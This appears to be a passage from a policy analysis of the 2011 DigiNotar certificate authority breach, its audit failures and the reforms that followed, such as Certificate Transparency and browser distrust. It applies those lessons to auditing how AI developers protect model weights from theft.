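The public learned of the problem 40 days after DigiNotar did, and not from DigiNotar. Google's Chrome browser warned the Gmail user because it made an extra check on certificates for Google's own websites. DigiNotar's staff had found evidence on 28 July that someone in Iran had checked a false certificate, but since the end of July they had believed the incident was contained. In *Operation Black Tulip*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised the company for not immediately telling customers or the authorities.

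### What the investigators found

Staff had to pass several electronic doors, a hand scanner and a PIN check to reach DigiNotar's servers in person, but the intruder could reach them over the network. All eight certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers under common administration. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), one username and password therefore gave access to all of them, and the password was easy to guess by automated trial and error. The web servers ran outdated software, and the investigators found no antivirus protection on the servers they examined.

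DigiNotar also had a form of two-party control, in which two people had to approve a normal request before staff processed it. The intruder avoided this rule by working directly on the certificate servers, whose software could sign requests automatically. An AI developer could have the same weakness if its system for approving access to weights is separate from the system that stores them and an administrator can log in to the storage directly.

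Special hardware protected the signing keys, but the intruder did not need to copy them. Once an employee had activated a key with a smartcard, anyone in control of the certificate server could use it. Automatic entries in some servers' logs indicate that keys were active during the break-in, and DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had activated them. Similarly, the tamper-proof device that RAND describes for SL5 could stop an intruder from taking the weights but might not stop the intruder from running the model.

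The logs were on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. DigiNotar therefore could not list every false certificate. Its validity service made the problem worse because it returned "good" for any certificate that had not been revoked, even one the company had no record of issuing. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the service to return "good" only for certificates it had on record.

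One control that did eventually work was an automated test that compared the certificates issued with the company's records. It exposed the false certificates on 19 July, when staff restored it after a failure. If it had been running daily, DigiNotar might have discovered the problem about nine days earlier. An auditor can check for this kind of failure by asking for the test's result from every day of the year.

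### Why the audit missed the weaknesses

DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee argued that the audits had never flagged the single domain or the lack of a central log. OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, replied that an auditor's silence does not prove that a security measure meets the standard (*Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, 2012). The trustee had an interest in defending DigiNotar's security, but OPTA did not dispute the claim about the audits.

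Timing probably explains little. The software on the web servers could have become outdated after March, but putting all the certificate servers in a single domain was a basic design choice, probably made before then.

The scope of the audit is only a partial explanation. The ETSI standard required DigiNotar to limit access to people who needed it for their jobs, even though the term "management system" suggests a focus on procedures. The Rotterdam District Court agreed with the regulator, OPTA, that DigiNotar's single domain broke this rule. The court found that firewalls separated the parts of the network on paper but not sufficiently in practice. Scope was a bigger problem for OPTA, because it supervised only qualified certificates and not the website certificates that the attackers used in Iran.

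The audit method is a more likely explanation. In *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (2012), Dirkx, of the Dutch government's audit service, reported that companies like DigiNotar had a full audit every three years and partial ones in between, always announced in advance. Some audits mainly covered the management process, while others also examined the technical setup. Government supervisors relied heavily on the auditors but paid little attention to this difference. OPTA and the court did not say which settings PwC had inspected, so it is unclear whether the auditors did not check the domain or checked it and found no problem.

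That gap also makes it hard to judge the auditors' competence. According to a 2011 commentary in Computable, a Dutch trade publication, an audit should certainly have revealed five of Fox-IT's findings, including the poor separation of the certificate servers. This is persuasive for the servers' shared domain, since an auditor could have found it by asking which accounts could administer each server. But PwC was not the only firm to miss something. The security firm that regularly ran DigiNotar's penetration tests investigated the break-in that July and reported that the intruder had compromised two certificate servers, but Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight.

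PwC withdrew its certificate on 21 September, citing the bankruptcy. DigiNotar had kept a valid certificate for more than three weeks after the breach became public. OPTA had not requested the March audit report before the crisis, because it usually collected such reports around August. *DigiNotar* (van der Meulen, 2013) lists lack of oversight among the weaknesses that let the problem grow into a disaster.

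### Stricter rules and public logs

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, introduced network security rules that took effect in 2013. The rules require authorities to scan for vulnerabilities every three months, run a penetration test at least once a year and keep their most important signing systems offline. Auditors now also check whether authorities follow these rules. The rules are easier to audit than a general duty to restrict access, because an auditor can see whether a quarterly scan took place.

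The second change, called Certificate Transparency, makes false certificates much harder to hide. It works in four steps:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without such promises. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates they did not request.

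Each log also publishes short fingerprints calculated from all its entries. If the log's operator deletes or changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match, so an intruder can't quietly remove the evidence the way one did at DigiNotar. The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if someone monitors them.

### When browser makers withdraw trust

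If a browser maker removes an authority from its trusted list, visitors to websites with that authority's certificates see a warning. In June 2024, Dickson (2024) announced in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American authority. Google complained that Entrust had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to keep its promises to improve. Entrust had not suffered a break-in like DigiNotar's. Dickson called the decision firm but said that Entrust might regain trust by showing real change.

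A year later, Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) says that an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of trusting it. This test is stricter than an audit, because an authority can fail it without breaking any single rule seriously enough to lose its certification.

The newer withdrawals are also gentler than DigiNotar's. Google announced the 2025 decision two months before it took effect and let websites keep their existing certificates until they expired. That would have been unsafe in DigiNotar's case, because nobody could reliably tell its genuine certificates from false ones.

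The sudden removal hurt DigiNotar's customers. The company had issued about 4,200 qualified certificates, according to Frantzen's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (2011). Notaries and bailiffs used many of them to register property deeds. Their professional bodies asked a court to delay the cancellation, but the court refused. Microsoft postponed an update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request.

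Browser makers also handle smaller problems in public. In July 2026, Chrome's staff told a Spanish certificate authority that some of its certificates broke a Chrome rule, and a report soon appeared on Mozilla's public tracker (clopez, 2026, *Firmaprofesional*). Some removals are not punishments, and Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* describes the April removals as routine maintenance, such as retiring old certificates.

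| Question | DigiNotar in 2011 | Certificate authorities today |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | ETSI, with Dutch law for qualified certificates | ETSI or WebTrust, plus the CA/Browser Forum and each browser maker |
| Which attacker does it assume? | None in particular | None in particular |
| Who tests? | An auditor that the company chooses and pays | The same, while browser makers and outsiders also check the public logs |
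| What do they test? | The management system, with varying technical depth | Management, network security and the certificates themselves |
| Who sees the result? | Anyone can see the certificate, and the regulator can request the report | Anyone can see the auditor's statement, the logs and many incident reports |
| What follows a failure? | Loss of certification, registration or browser trust | Repairs and public explanations, or loss of browser trust |

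The main weakness of this system is the power it gives a few companies. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it can remove competitors when it decides which authorities Chrome trusts. The public record of incidents makes an unfair decision easier to spot, but an authority has no regulator to appeal to if Google disagrees with it.

### What could work for model weights

The network rules would transfer most easily to AI developers. An auditor could count how many weight stores one administrator's account can open. At DigiNotar, one account could open all the certificate servers. The auditor could also check that access logs go to a separate machine that the storage administrators cannot change. Fox-IT recommended placing such a machine behind a one-way connection.

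A developer could keep a private list of every copy of the weights and publish only the list's cryptographic fingerprint each day, since a public list would help a thief choose a target. An auditor could later check the list against the published fingerprints to see whether anyone had altered it. This would cost little and make an old copy much harder for a disloyal administrator to hide, but the list would still omit any copy made in a way that bypassed the logging.

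Logs are much more effective against false certificates than against stolen weights. A false certificate is useful only if the attacker shows it to a victim's browser, which can reject it or raise an alarm. A thief can run stolen weights on private computers without showing them to anyone. Chips could in principle be designed to block unregistered models, but the thief would look for chips without that restriction. A developer also can't cancel stolen weights the way Microsoft cancelled its stolen key.

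Withdrawing trust would therefore have to work mainly as a deterrent, giving developers a reason to protect their weights before a theft. No organisation currently has the power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate authorities. Cloud companies could refuse to host a developer with poor security, but the largest ones also build competing models or invest in developers. Large customers could refuse to buy from such a developer, but they would need an audit result they trusted. The proposed body to inspect AI auditors could keep a list of acceptable audits, but the list would have little effect without a law or the support of major buyers.

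Whoever held this power should be able to use it gradually, as Chrome does. A regulator could let customers keep using a developer's current models while blocking new releases until the developer had repaired its security and passed another audit. That threat would be more believable than shutting down a service that hospitals or banks rely on, because it would be less disruptive. But a developer that expects severe punishment has a reason to hide a theft, as DigiNotar hid its break-in. The penalty should therefore be much heavier for a developer that conceals a theft than for one that reports it promptly.
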